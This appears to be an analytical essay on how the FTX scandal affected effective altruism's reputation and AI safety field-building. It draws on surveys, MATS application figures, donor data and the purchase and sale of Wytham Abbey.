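For a fellowship or a university group, the opinions of students who have not yet joined anything matter more than those of committed members. In a survey of students on American campuses, commissioned by Rethink Priorities and conducted between November 2022 and February 2023, most respondents had not encountered effective altruism. Of the 233 who had, only 13 (5.6 percent) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what effective altruism meant or where they had first heard of it.

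Those questions were a poor way to find out whether the scandal had changed anyone's mind. A student who had left a reading group in disgust over FTX could truthfully have answered that she first heard of effective altruism from a friend and that it meant giving to charities that work, and she would not have been counted among the 13. One reader of the results proposed asking students directly what concerns, if any, they had about effective altruism.

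In May 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism asked some organizers of its university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus. The average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organizers mentioned FTX. Both said they had not seen any effect, though one thought this might change in the fall. The organizers were well placed to notice hostility at their own events, but less likely to hear from students who stayed away.

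At least one group had trouble later. In *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?*, from early 2024, a first-time organizer described people on campus who treated FTX and similar examples as representative of the whole movement. The organizer thought some skepticism was warranted, and did not claim that other groups had the same experience.

### The American public

Most Americans don't know what effective altruism is, so they can't hold FTX against it. Rethink Priorities began *Pulse*, its series of national surveys, with 4,890 adults between July and September 2024, and surveyed about 5,600 more between February and April 2025. It adjusted both sets of results to match the adult population on age, sex, income, education, race, party and location.

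In both surveys, about 12 percent of respondents claimed to have heard of effective altruism. But 8 percent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities made up. People seem to recognize the separate words and assume they have heard the phrase before.

Some made-up phrases sound more familiar than others, so subtracting 8 from 12 would not give a reliable figure for real awareness. Rethink Priorities instead asked people who claimed to know the term whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and those who said yes had to explain it in their own words. Under the stricter of two standards, an explanation counted if it clearly referred to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person associated with the movement. Definitions copied from the internet did not count. About 1 percent of adults passed.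 Under the looser standard, which allowed vaguer explanations, the estimate was between 1 and 2 percent.

Far more people had heard of the scandal than of the movement. In the 2025 survey, 16 percent said they knew of FTX and 20 percent knew of Bankman-Fried, both down two or three points from the previous summer. Only 4 percent said they knew of Open Philanthropy. Even if some respondents were mistaken, most people who had heard of the fraud could not have explained effective altruism, let alone blamed an AI safety fellowship for its connection to the movement.

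The FTX scandal can do little damage to AI safety projects' reputations among people who don't know what effective altruism is. The risk is greater among people who have heard of both FTX and effective altruism but have never dealt with the projects themselves. Such people are uncommon nationally, but they may be common where AI safety projects look for support. Awareness of effective altruism was higher among men, people aged 25 to 45, high earners and graduates of several top universities.

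Rethink Priorities also described effective altruism in a few neutral sentences to people who had not heard of it. In 2025, 57 percent reacted positively, 36 percent were neutral and 7 percent reacted negatively. Reactions were slightly less favorable than in 2024, and declined most clearly among Republicans, older people and those with less education. FTX probably does not explain the decline, because the description did not mention it and fewer people remembered it by then.

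In 2025, 67 percent of Democrats reacted positively to the description, compared with 50 percent of Republicans. In 2024, Republicans and Democrats had given AI risk similar ratings as a cause. An AI safety project that speaks to both parties may therefore find it easier to present its subject than to present the movement. Both surveys took place well before the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026. Rethink Priorities had planned at least three more surveys after the first, but does not appear to have published one from 2026.

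### People who know about both FTX and effective altruism

Most of the few Americans who really knew of effective altruism viewed it positively. *Pulse 2024* reports that 51 percent of those who met the stricter standard for knowing of it were positive and 38 percent negative, compared with 70 and 22 percent of those who met the looser standard. In 2025, 65 to 70 percent were positive and 20 to 28 percent negative, depending on the standard.

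People who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower. In the 2025 survey, among respondents who met the stricter standard, the average rating was 4.4 for those who had heard of FTX and 5.6 for those who had not, with higher numbers being more favorable. Under the looser standard, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. Both gaps were statistically significant. A smaller study in early 2023 found a gap in the same direction, but its size was very uncertain.

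The survey can't establish that learning about FTX lowered people's ratings of effective altruism by about a point, because people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the fraud. Those who follow financial news closely may already be more skeptical of wealthy donors and ambitious charities, and would then have rated effective altruism lower even if FTX had never existed. People who already disliked the movement may also have paid more attention to coverage of the scandal.

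The group is also small, at 56 people (1% of 5,600), and Rethink Priorities then divided it by whether each person knew of FTX. Under the stricter standard, the share of negative opinions fell by at least ten percentage points between 2024 and 2025, yet Rethink Priorities could not reliably distinguish the two years' results. A survey that can't confirm a change of that size could easily miss real harm or a real recovery.

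Only nine respondents in the 2024 survey mentioned FTX when explaining what effective altruism was, but all nine viewed the movement negatively, and they made up more than half of those who knew of it and disliked it. Respondents who mentioned Bankman-Fried met the stricter standard for knowing of effective altruism, even if they knew nothing else about it. Rethink Priorities noted that this could help explain why opinions were less favorable under that standard.

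### The dispute over what the results mean

In June 2023 Ben West, then interim managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, reviewed the available surveys and concluded that FTX's collapse "hasn't, overall, impacted sentiments toward EA very much". He acknowledged that it had hurt many people in the community and damaged trust in its leaders. But he thought members overestimated how much outsiders cared about it, and that any hostility they met was more likely to come from the movement's association with the technology industry or with earning to give.

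Several readers thought he had understated the harm. One argued that satisfaction scores like these are usually between about 7 and 9.5, because people who would give a 3 have already left. A drop of half a point or more is therefore large relative to that range, the reader said. Another stressed that nearly a third of respondents had lost substantial trust in the leadership.

A longer reply followed on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2023. Its author complained that West's review, like the summary of the original survey, had left out the 38 percent who were less likely to associate with effective altruism. They also noted that the survey came before some of the worst news, including allegations that leaders of the movement had been warned about Bankman-Fried, and argued that donations, pledges and newsletter subscriptions gave a bleaker picture than the surveys.

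West kept his view of the general public and suspected that he and his critics were answering different questions. He predicted that the next survey would show the opinions of people inside the movement moving back toward their level before FTX. He said the Centre might change some of its priorities if he expected the answers to be the same as in December 2022 or worse.

The prediction was wrong on the most direct measure, since average satisfaction had fallen a little further by the end of 2023. Trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre had also slipped. Respondents believed they were happier than just after the collapse, which West could cite, but their memories of that period had proved unreliable.

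His reading holds up much better for the public, because most people had no opinion of the movement for the fraud to change. An average over so many uninformed people can also hide a serious loss. If 10 people in 1,000 know of a movement and all 10 turn against it, the movement loses everyone who might have helped it, even though 99 percent of the group is unaffected.

The critics were right about the community, although their evidence is about effective altruism as a whole. People most interested in AI risk had fewer concerns from the start. Very few respondents said they had stopped giving or working.

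### The people the surveys missed

AI safety projects depend most on groups that these surveys hardly reached, including government officials, major donors, senior AI researchers and journalists. A national sample of 5,600 will contain few of them, and even fewer who know effective altruism well enough to explain it. Rethink Priorities surveyed some highly educated and well-informed Americans in early 2023, but education is a poor proxy for having the power to help or harm a project.

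West had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. He found this plausible, but guessed that effective altruists in policy also overestimated how closely others followed the movement's troubles. His evidence on major donors consisted of anecdotes from fundraisers. When a reader suggested surveying machine learning researchers, leading academics and people in the Bay Area technology industry, he agreed it would be useful but knew of no plans to do so.

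Another member of the community was almost certain that the movement had lost credibility with people who mattered. This person wrote that friendly organizations had explicitly said they did not want to be publicly associated with it because of its brand. One person's account can't show how often this happened, or whether FTX was the reason. But the surveys would not pick up an organization that keeps working with effective altruists in private and leaves their name off its website. Such an organization might not think any worse of them.

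## Whether AI safety projects lost applicants, staff or donors

After FTX collapsed, fewer people joined effective altruism, gave through its funds or signed up for its newsletter. The decline lasted about two years. AI safety projects mostly grew over the same period, so it is hard to tell whether they would have grown faster without the scandals.

### Effective altruism's decline and recovery

The writer who disputed Ben West's reading of the surveys in October 2023 relied mainly on two public dashboards, one from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and one from EA Funds, the group of funds that included the LTFF.

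The movement's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month between June 2020 and the start of November 2022, then lost an average of 153 a month from December 2022 to September 2023. New pledges at Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away a tenth of their income, were about 70 percent below their 2022 rate.

EA Funds also lost donors. From its start in 2017 until the collapse, it had at least as many donors each month as in the same month a year earlier. After the collapse it had fewer, and the shortfall grew from about 10 percent in early 2023 to about 20 percent in September. December is normally the best month for charities. In the previous five years, EA Funds had averaged 36 percent more donors in December than in November, but in December 2022 it had only 6 percent more.

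The loss of FTX's grants doesn't easily explain why small donors left. If anything, it gave them a reason to give more, because the projects they cared about had less money. Some donors had probably lost money as technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell, but the speed of the change suggests that many were reacting to the news. The newsletter figures are harder to interpret because they are net figures. Disillusioned readers may have unsubscribed, or CEA may have had less money to attract new ones.

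80,000 Hours' website visits, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for advice dipped in the first half of 2023, but its figures overall showed no large effect. A member of its outreach staff argued that many of the movement's other numbers had only returned to normal after an unusual 2022. This fits the Effective Altruism Forum, which had about as many active users in August 2023 as in August 2022, but not the newsletter, which had lost subscribers in only one month of the previous two and a half years. The work of 80,000 Hours' three full-time outreach staff may have hidden some of the damage.

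The decline slowed but continued through 2024. CEA then reported that engagement with its programs grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025. The number of people trying out effective altruism, for example by reading several pages of its website, rose from about 47,000 to 58,000, and the number who took part more regularly rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. The newsletter was also growing again and had almost 64,000 subscribers by early 2026. EA Global (2025) reported 1,596 people at its London conference, 12 percent more than the year before and its largest attendance up to then.

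This recovery could have come from CEA's efforts to grow, even if people had not forgiven the movement. CEA had made growth a priority and tripled the number of its EA Summit events from three to nine. The number of people logging in to the Forum, where CEA had no new events to offer, rose by only 1 percent. But CEA's spending hardly changed, so the growth did not come simply from spending more. A movement with a ruined reputation would also have struggled to fill the extra events.

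### Applications to AI safety programs

MATS has published the most useful series of applicant numbers for an AI safety project. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, reported 461 applicants, and MATS (2024) reported 429 for the following winter. The later figures come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) and deserve some caution, because that analysis's description of applicants' education contradicts its own table.

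| MATS cohort | Applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Summer programs attract more people than winter ones, so the fair comparison is between the same seasons. On that basis applications rose every year.

MATS's application figures begin after FTX failed, so they can't show whether the program lost applicants in the first months afterwards. They are more informative about the OpenAI crisis, because MATS took applications for summer 2024 in March and early April of that year, about four months after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. It received more than twice as many as for the previous summer.

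Part of that jump came from a change in procedure. In 2023, most applicants had to answer demanding questions set by individual mentors. For summer 2024, MATS added a general first stage before the mentors' questions, which probably made it easier to apply. MATS changed the procedure again for summer 2026, when it began reviewing applications centrally. Even so, it seems unlikely that easier forms hid a large loss of applicants, especially since applications to Kairos's SPAR program for beginners also more than doubled in six months.

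The number of applicants is a better measure of reputation than the number of fellows, which depends on money and mentors. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows for the last summer before FTX's collapse, and there were 60 a year later. MATS turned away about 85 percent of applicants to its next program and said it lacked the funding to admit as many as its mentors wanted. It also cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more places. MATS heard of one person who had not applied because the new stipend was too low. Counting that person among applicants lost after FTX would confuse the effect of lower pay with the effect of a damaged reputation.

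The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was more exposed to the OpenAI crisis, since Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had sat on its board. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, a record 74 people took part in its full-time fellowships that year. This figure is again for places, not applicants, but it means GovAI had enough money and acceptable candidates to run its largest program yet two years after the crisis.

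### Organizations and staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the AI safety field as a whole had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, nearly triple the same author's 2022 estimate of about 400. The 2025 total was divided almost evenly between technical research and other work such as policy and advocacy.

The analysis lists each organization's founding year, so readers can check whether fewer were founded after FTX collapsed. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list but counts once here. A few organizations that do both kinds of work appear in both columns.

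| Founded in | Technical organizations | Policy, advocacy and other organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

Four fewer technical organizations started in 2023 than in 2022. A shortage of grants would have this effect, and a bad reputation could too, but a difference this small could easily be chance. More policy groups started in 2023 than in 2022, which gives some reason to doubt that reputation caused the drop in technical organizations. Policy groups need the trust of officials, who should be among the people most sensitive to scandal.

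The table probably understates how many projects started in 2022, because its author compiled the list in 2025 with an AI search tool and then checked the organizations' websites, which would miss most projects that opened in 2022 and closed within a year. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that many field-building projects had started around the summer of 2022, when funding was plentiful, and that MATS was one of the few to survive. MATS had never taken money from FTX. Kidd credited its survival to its policies for looking after participants and, above all, to working out how Open Philanthropy chose whom to fund and building a similar process. He did not mention the scandals' effect on anyone's reputation.

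The staff figures have other weaknesses. The analysis uses each organization's 2025 staff count for all its earlier years, so its growth curve could not show layoffs in 2023, however large. Readers also pointed out that the list leaves out people who work on AI safety at organizations that don't use the term, and counts some people who work on other things. About 135 of the 1,100 posts are at government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, which don't depend on donors.

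### Donors

Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, gave more after the scandals. Its yearly spending on AI safety rose severalfold between 2023 and 2025, although the later totals include more kinds of work. Kidd recalled that Open Philanthropy used to discuss MATS's choice of research in detail but later trusted it to choose mentors without consultation, which suggests that the funder had not lost confidence in the field.

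Small donors may have behaved differently. The LTFF raised about $1.3 million in the first eight months of 2023 and another $875,000 in September, so one or two large gifts could have changed the year's total. EA Funds as a whole raised 23 percent less in the first nine months of 2023 than in the same months of 2022, and 57 percent less than in 2021, a particularly strong year. The number of donors, which varies less than the amount given, also fell, but the dashboard does not show how many of the donors who stopped giving had supported AI safety.

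The LTFF's later history is weak evidence about its reputation. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) says that the fund was in "maintenance mode" while CEA looked for someone to lead it, and the fund closed that August. The Animal Welfare Fund, which also carried the EA Funds brand, had a full-time leader and raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The brand evidently did not stop donors from giving to a fund that was asking for money.

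### What people say they lost

Counts leave out people who never applied, so first-hand accounts matter too. The clearest is from CEA's chief executive, who wrote that damage to the effective altruism brand, "real and imagined", made some possible recruits to its communications team nervous. CEA had one full-time communications employee at the start of 2025 and wanted seven by the end of the year, but finished with three. He also wrote that hiring was hard because few people have the right mix of skills and knowledge, many organizations compete for them, and some experienced professionals don't want to build a department from almost nothing.

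One candidate told CEA that she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put effective altruism on her resume. She applied after reading an April Fools' post that made fun of people who hide their ties to the movement. Her account is good evidence that the label can put off a capable person, because she had no obvious reason to invent it. However, CEA would not have heard from candidates who were put off and never applied.

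Both accounts concern jobs in which a person would have to defend effective altruism in public or have its name on a resume. An engineer considering an AI safety fellowship would worry less about this, if at all. Despite these concerns, CEA's total staff grew from 42 to 66 that year. The closest example of a refused partnership is an anonymous report that friendly organizations avoided associating publicly with the movement.

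### Why comparing before and after doesn't work

Comparing a project's figures for 2022 with those for 2023 does not reliably measure the damage, because too much else changed at the same time, with some changes raising the figures and others lowering them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. It made millions of people think about advanced AI for the first time, and some of them looked for ways to work on its risks. A fellowship could have lost a fifth of its usual applicants because of FTX and gained twice that number because of ChatGPT, so its total would still have grown. A reader of the October 2023 figures made the same point with a stock market analogy. If the market is up 25 percent, a company's industry is up 35 percent, and the company's stock is flat, investors have probably become less optimistic about the company.

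The loss of FTX's money, by contrast, made it harder for projects to attract people, even if their reputations were unharmed. Programs with less to spend advertise less, pay lower stipends and run fewer events. The higher funding bar extended this effect to projects that had never received an FTX grant.

The 2022 figures were also unusually high. That August, William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book about effective altruism's long-term concerns, with a large publicity campaign. The movement's homepage had received between 10,000 and 20,000 views a month for five years, but it received about 50,000 in October. Views almost doubled in November, when many visitors presumably came because of the fraud. Comparisons that start from those months exaggerate the later fall. Views of the website's introductory page had started to decline in February 2022, nine months before the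 collapse, and the book may only have interrupted that decline.

In early 2023 the press and Forum users discussed other bad news about the movement besides FTX: a sexual misconduct case, an old racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the purchase of Wytham Abbey. Someone who stopped giving in March 2023 may have been reacting to any of these.

The same problem will affect figures from late 2026. Concern about AI rose again that September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, just as the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name. Even if applications to AI safety programs rise in 2027, the attacks may have deterred some people from applying.

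### How a better comparison would work

A method called difference-in-differences deals with some of these problems. It compares the change in a group that an event should have affected with the change in a similar group that it should not have affected. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as ChatGPT's release, cancels out.

In an invented example, ten AI safety fellowships used the words "effective altruism" in their names or advertising before FTX collapsed, and ten similar ones did not.

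| Invented example | Applications in the year before | Applications in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships with the label | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| Fellowships without the label | 800 | 1,200 | +50% |

Applications to the labeled fellowships rose from 1,000 to 1,100. If they would otherwise have grown by 50 percent, as applications to the other fellowships did, they would have reached 1,500. Under that assumption, the label reduced applications by 400, or about 27 percent of the expected total. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this effect because it would show only the increase of 100.

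The calculation depends on several assumptions, and each of them could fail.

The most important assumption is that without the scandal both groups would have grown at the same rate. If the labeled fellowships mostly attracted people who cared about global poverty as well as AI, ChatGPT would have raised their applications less, and the method would wrongly attribute the difference to FTX. The assumption would be easier to believe if the two groups had also grown at the same rate in 2020 and 2021. The estimate also depends on comparing growth rates. If both groups would instead have gained the same number of applications, the labeled fellowships should have gone from 1,000 to 1,400, and the loss is 300 rather than 400.

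The estimate also assumes that the scandal did not affect applications to the unlabeled fellowships. If 100 people avoided the labeled fellowships and applied to the unlabeled ones instead, the unlabeled group would otherwise have grown from 800 to 1,100, or 37.5 percent. At that rate, the labeled group would have reached 1,375 applications, so it lost 275. Of those, 100 went to another AI safety fellowship, so the field lost only 175. But if FTX made people distrust every AI safety project, the unlabeled group lost applicants too, and the true loss was larger than 400. The comparison would not detect harm that fell equally on both groups.

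The method also requires that nothing else affected one group more than the other. Labeled fellowships were probably more likely to depend on FTX money. If they had less to spend on advertising afterward, a researcher could mistake the effect for damage to their reputation. Limiting the comparison to fellowships with secure funding could avoid this, though few might remain.

Finally, the researcher has to group the fellowships by whether they used the label before the collapse. If the most damaged fellowships dropped the label in 2023 and the researcher sorted them by their new names, their losses would be counted in the unlabeled group, and the label would seem less harmful than it was. Even if the researcher does all this correctly, 20 fellowships is a small sample, and a new director or a clumsy application form at two or three of them could change the result.

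No available set of figures meets these conditions. CEA's programs and MATS are the nearest equivalents of a labeled and an unlabeled group, but they are a poor match. CEA's programs shrank moderately in 2023 and 2024, while MATS's summer applications more than doubled. Harm from the label could explain this difference, but so could ChatGPT making people more interested in AI than in effective altruism. The gap in growth nearly disappeared in 2025, when CEA's programs grew by 20 to 25 percent and MATS's summer applications by 23 percent. If the label did cause the earlier gap, most of its effect on growth seems to have worn off by 2025, although the people lost in 2023 and 2024 may not have come back.

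### How strong the evidence is

There is much better evidence about effective altruism than about AI safety projects, and much better evidence that activity fell than about why it fell.

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People became less active in effective altruism after FTX | Shown | Subscribers, pledges and donors all turned down at about the same time |
| Damage to the movement's reputation caused part of that decline | Plausible, and likely for small donors | They left quickly, and the loss of FTX's grants gave them no reason to |
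| The label made some people reluctant to work for effective altruism organizations | Shown, but nobody knows how many | CEA heard it from candidates |
| AI safety projects lost some applicants, staff or partners because of the scandals | Plausible | The same worry could apply to them, and growth would hide it |
| The scandals made AI safety as a whole shrink, or drove away its main donor | Unsupported | Applications, staff and large grants all grew |

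The fourth claim matters most to AI safety projects, and a few organizations could do a lot to settle it. MATS presumably still has its 2022 application records. Fellowships could ask people who decline an offer or abandon an application whether the program's funders or its ties to effective altruism affected their decision. University organizers could compare sign-ups for AI safety groups and effective altruism groups on the same campus, which would control for many differences between the two kinds of project, though not for the effect of ChatGPT.

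### How a growing field can still lose people

The AI safety field could have grown and still suffered a serious loss of workers because of the scandals. It nearly tripled in size, to 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. If it would have had 1,300 without the scandals, to use an invented figure, then it lost 200. Nobody has a good estimate of how many it would have had.

Losing even a few applicants can also matter if they are exceptional. MATS has many more applicants than places, so the program would still have been full in summer 2023 if 50 average candidates had stayed away. But MATS believes that most of its value comes from a few exceptional people, and one mentor in that round received no application good enough to accept. If one outstanding candidate had stayed away because of FTX, the number of applicants would have been 461 instead of 462, and a mentor might have gone without a student.

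The field's funding could also become less secure even as the total rose. In its best month of 2023, the LTFF raised less than a million dollars, which is little compared with Coefficient Giving's $351 million two years later. If every small donor had left, the field's total would barely have changed, but the individuals the LTFF supported would have had one less place to apply, and the field would have depended even more on Moskovitz and Tuna.

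## Two community venues: Wytham Abbey and Lighthaven

An organizer who dislikes a venue's reputation can book another, so venues are a good place to check whether bad publicity drives partners away. Two venues that AI safety groups used drew a lot of hostile publicity after FTX collapsed. Critics mocked Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a luxury. They objected to Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley, mainly because of some of its speakers.

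### The case for buying Wytham Abbey

Claire Zabel, who ran Open Philanthropy's program for growing the longtermist community, investigated the grant. She later explained that when Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, the field seemed to have more money than good projects to spend it on. Her team was experimenting with approving proposals by default if they were ready to start and served its main goals.

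One of those goals was to get more people into careers in areas such as AI risk. Her team had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, and events had strongly influenced many of them, particularly events where newcomers met people who already worked in the field. Open Philanthropy was supporting dozens of events a year. Problems with rented venues sometimes emerged during an event, and some organizers had to move everyone to another building halfway through.

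Zabel also expected that, unlike rent, most of the purchase price could be recovered by reselling the building, though possibly at a loss. Her team therefore estimated the real cost to be in the low millions of dollars, far below the purchase price.

Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation* lists two grants totaling £17,324,697 (about $23.2 million) for the purchase, renovation and operation of Wytham Abbey. Effective Ventures bought the house on April 1, 2022. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) shows that it moved £14,976,340 into a separate fund on completing the purchase, so the price was just under £15 million. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had sought the funding, and his wife committed their own money to a small part of the costs.

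Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures agreed that if Wytham Abbey proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, Effective Ventures would sell it and spend the proceeds on its own operations. Open Philanthropy could then recover its money indirectly by giving Effective Ventures less in later years. One critic pointed out that this would work only if Open Philanthropy kept funding Effective Ventures, and warned that the resale price of such an unusual property would depend on who was looking for one at the time.

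### How the purchase became a scandal

The New Yorker's mention of the "palatial estate" in August 2022 drew little attention. In early December, less than a month after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, posted about the purchase on Twitter. People were soon calling the house a castle. None of the money had come from FTX, but readers who had just learned about Bankman-Fried had little reason to separate the two stories. Even in 2026, Civil Society's headline about the sale called the seller a "crypto-backed charity". Effective Ventures had taken FTX money, but the headline could easily mislead readers about who had paid for the house.

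Some defenders objected to the word "castle". One wrote that the English countryside is full of manor houses, and that a conference center is a better use for them than most. Another compared the price with that of new university buildings, which often cost between $10 million and $50 million. These comparisons help to show whether the price was normal, but not whether the money could have done more good elsewhere, which is the question effective altruists had become known for asking about charities.

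The objection grew sharper in late 2023, when small projects were short of money. One writer calculated that £15 million would fund nine of them, including AI Safety Camp, for almost eight years. A reader replied that Open Philanthropy still had billions of dollars, so selling Wytham Abbey would hardly change which projects it funded. That was probably true, but little comfort to an organizer who had lost part of a grant and still had to defend the purchase to newcomers.

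Critics also complained about how Open Philanthropy had made the grant. Zabel had investigated it while serving as a trustee of Effective Ventures, which received the money. She answered that large funders commonly sit on the boards of organizations they support, that both organizations knew about her two roles, and that Effective Ventures did not pay her. One critic, who had worked for nonprofits for 12 years, had never seen such an arrangement and asked why a colleague could not have assessed the grant. Open Philanthropy had also not yet published the grant when the story broke, which Zabel attributed to a backlog. These complaints are about the two organizations' conduct and would have been equally reasonable if Effective Ventures had bought an ordinary office building.

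Other AI safety groups had no part in this, and Zabel regretted not having thought more about them. Open Philanthropy's staff had discussed how the purchase would reflect on Open Philanthropy, but had thought too little about how it would reflect on others. Zabel had seen the venue as a resource for people working on existential risk, and had not thought enough about the name of the charity that would own it, then called the Centre for Effective Altruism.

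### Owning compared with renting

Supporters' early estimates ranged from a moderate saving to a small extra cost, compared with renting space for events that would have happened anyway. Readers can roughly check these estimates against the charity's accounts.

The cost of owning a building includes both its running costs and the return the purchase money could have earned elsewhere. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) shows spending of about £1.1 million from two Wytham Abbey funds, £964,000 from one and £151,000 from the other. The smaller amount is probably mostly depreciation. A 4 percent return on £15 million, roughly what a landlord near Oxford might earn, adds £600,000. Owning the Abbey therefore cost about £1.7 million a year.

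To estimate the cost of renting, suppose each event hosts 30 people for four days, with beds, meals and meeting rooms. A plain venue might charge £200 per person per day, the cheapest overnight rate one commenter quoted for a Cambridge college. Prices in Oxford look similar or lower. Hire Space's *Clifford Barclay Lecture Theatre* gives a daytime rate of £56 per person, and the site also lists Egrove Park, a university conference site with 63 bedrooms, from £85. A hotel might charge £500 per person per day, based on another commenter's figure of $2,000 for a three-day conference. An event would then cost £24,000 at the plain venue and £60,000 at the hotel.

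| Events a year | Owning Wytham Abbey | Renting a plain venue | Renting a hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £1.7 million | £0.5 million | £1.2 million |
| 30 | £1.7 million | £0.7 million | £1.8 million |
| 40 | £1.7 million | £1.0 million | £2.4 million |

On these assumptions, the Abbey becomes cheaper than the hotel at about 29 events a year, and cheaper than the plain venue at about 71, which is more than one a week.

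The Abbey hosted about 30 events in the year to June 2023 and about 20 the next year, when it closed early. It had hoped for about 40. It spent almost £2 million in the first year, partly on repairs to the wiring, heating, fire safety systems and drains. With £600,000 added to its spending for the forgone return, the cost per event was about £86,000 in both years, well above even the cost at the hotel.

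The comparison is unfair to the Abbey in some ways. Its running costs included a house manager, a chef and events staff, and organizers who rent a venue may have to pay separately for some of that work. The repairs would not have recurred every year. The table also doesn't measure how well an event goes. One organizer used the Abbey for a retreat that brought together AI alignment researchers and specialists in active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. The organizer thought the retreat was valuable for alignment research and the Oxford location was very useful.

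### How much the publicity counted

Max Daniel, the main person who worked on Open Philanthropy's later evaluation of the Abbey, recommended ending the funding and selling the house. He judged that the past events had not been worth the cost of running the building, even without counting the money tied up in it. By then the loss of FTX's grants had raised the funding bar. He wrote that the Abbey would have comfortably cleared the 2021 bar.

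Daniel then considered whether the venue might do better in future, which was a closer call. Publicity was among his ten most important considerations at this stage, but not his top three. He gave more weight to the Abbey's record, practical limits such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and his assumptions about which kinds of event were most valuable.

He thought bad publicity mattered mainly because it made some organizations less willing to hold events at the Abbey. He added that some of them were more worried about being associated with effective altruism in general than about the coverage of the house. This is better evidence of reputational spillover than most, because it comes from a named person who had studied a particular venue. But he did not say how many organizations felt this way or what had made them wary.

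Alexander Berger, who was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive when it approved the purchase, regretted not objecting at the time. He had seen little risk to Open Philanthropy itself and had concluded that it was not his place to stop the grant. He had not foreseen that people would treat an "effective altruist castle" as a symbol of hypocrisy, or that this would hurt people and organizations that had nothing to do with it. He wanted a higher standard for grants whose wasteful appearance could harm others, but he also warned that fear of bad publicity can paralyze an organization. He was not troubled that the grant fell below the later funding bar. He thought a funder whose expected money drops by half should find some of its earlier grants unattractive, unless it had been too cautious before.

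One commenter doubted that cost-effectiveness had decided the sale of the Abbey, arguing that if Berger's regret was mostly about appearances, a better estimate would hardly have prevented it. Another replied that most of the reputational damage had already happened by 2024, so Berger could regret the purchase and still think it right to keep the house. The reply seems correct, because selling could prevent further harm but not undo the harm of 2022.

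Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, was the most forceful critic of the sale. He argued that Effective Ventures would either have to leave the building empty for years or accept a huge loss, and that concern about reputation had driven the decision. Open Philanthropy staff had told him they now gave reputation much more weight. He feared that critics would attack more projects if they saw that a large enough online mob could close one. Habryka had a personal interest in the issue, because Lightcone also ran a venue and depended on donors who might worry about its public image.

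Another commenter objected to dismissing such concerns as "optics". The commenter argued that if a charity buys a mansion and won't publish the calculation behind it, outsiders can reasonably conclude that the charity is badly run. A funder that treats every complaint as a misunderstanding would miss this kind of warning.

Daniel's account is better evidence than Habryka's about why Open Philanthropy acted, because Daniel did the evaluation. But he was describing his employer's decision and did not give the figures behind it. He also conceded that if the estimate had been more favorable, he would have spent longer on possible harm to other projects, which he guessed would have been a moderately strong reason against funding the Abbey. He expected Open Philanthropy's leaders, or possibly Moskovitz and Tuna, to scrutinize any recommendation to continue unusually closely. The publicity probably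 did not decide the outcome, but a modestly favorable estimate might not have been enough to save the Abbey.

### What the sale showed about the original estimate

The Abbey stopped hosting events in spring 2024. That summer Effective Ventures put it on the market at the original purchase price of about £15 million. It later cut the guide price to £5.95 million on the advice of property experts. The sale went through in November 2025. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) gives the final price as £6 million, while Civil Society reported £5.95 million.

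Wytham Abbey's price fell 60 percent in less than four years, which Effective Ventures blamed on weaker demand for country estates. The fall was so large that the charity may also have overpaid for the house. The bad publicity could have put off some buyers too, though a family looking for a country house had little reason to care about it.

The Abbey's sale lost almost £9 million, or about $12 million at the exchange rate of the original grants. Zabel's team had expected the whole project to cost a few million dollars. Adding roughly £3 million in running costs brings the total to about £12 million for about 50 events, or £240,000 each. Nobody knew the sale price until 2025, so it would be unfair to judge the 2021 decision by it. But the team's cost estimate depended heavily on the resale value, and the critic's warning about unusual properties would have been a good reason to assume a much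 lower value.

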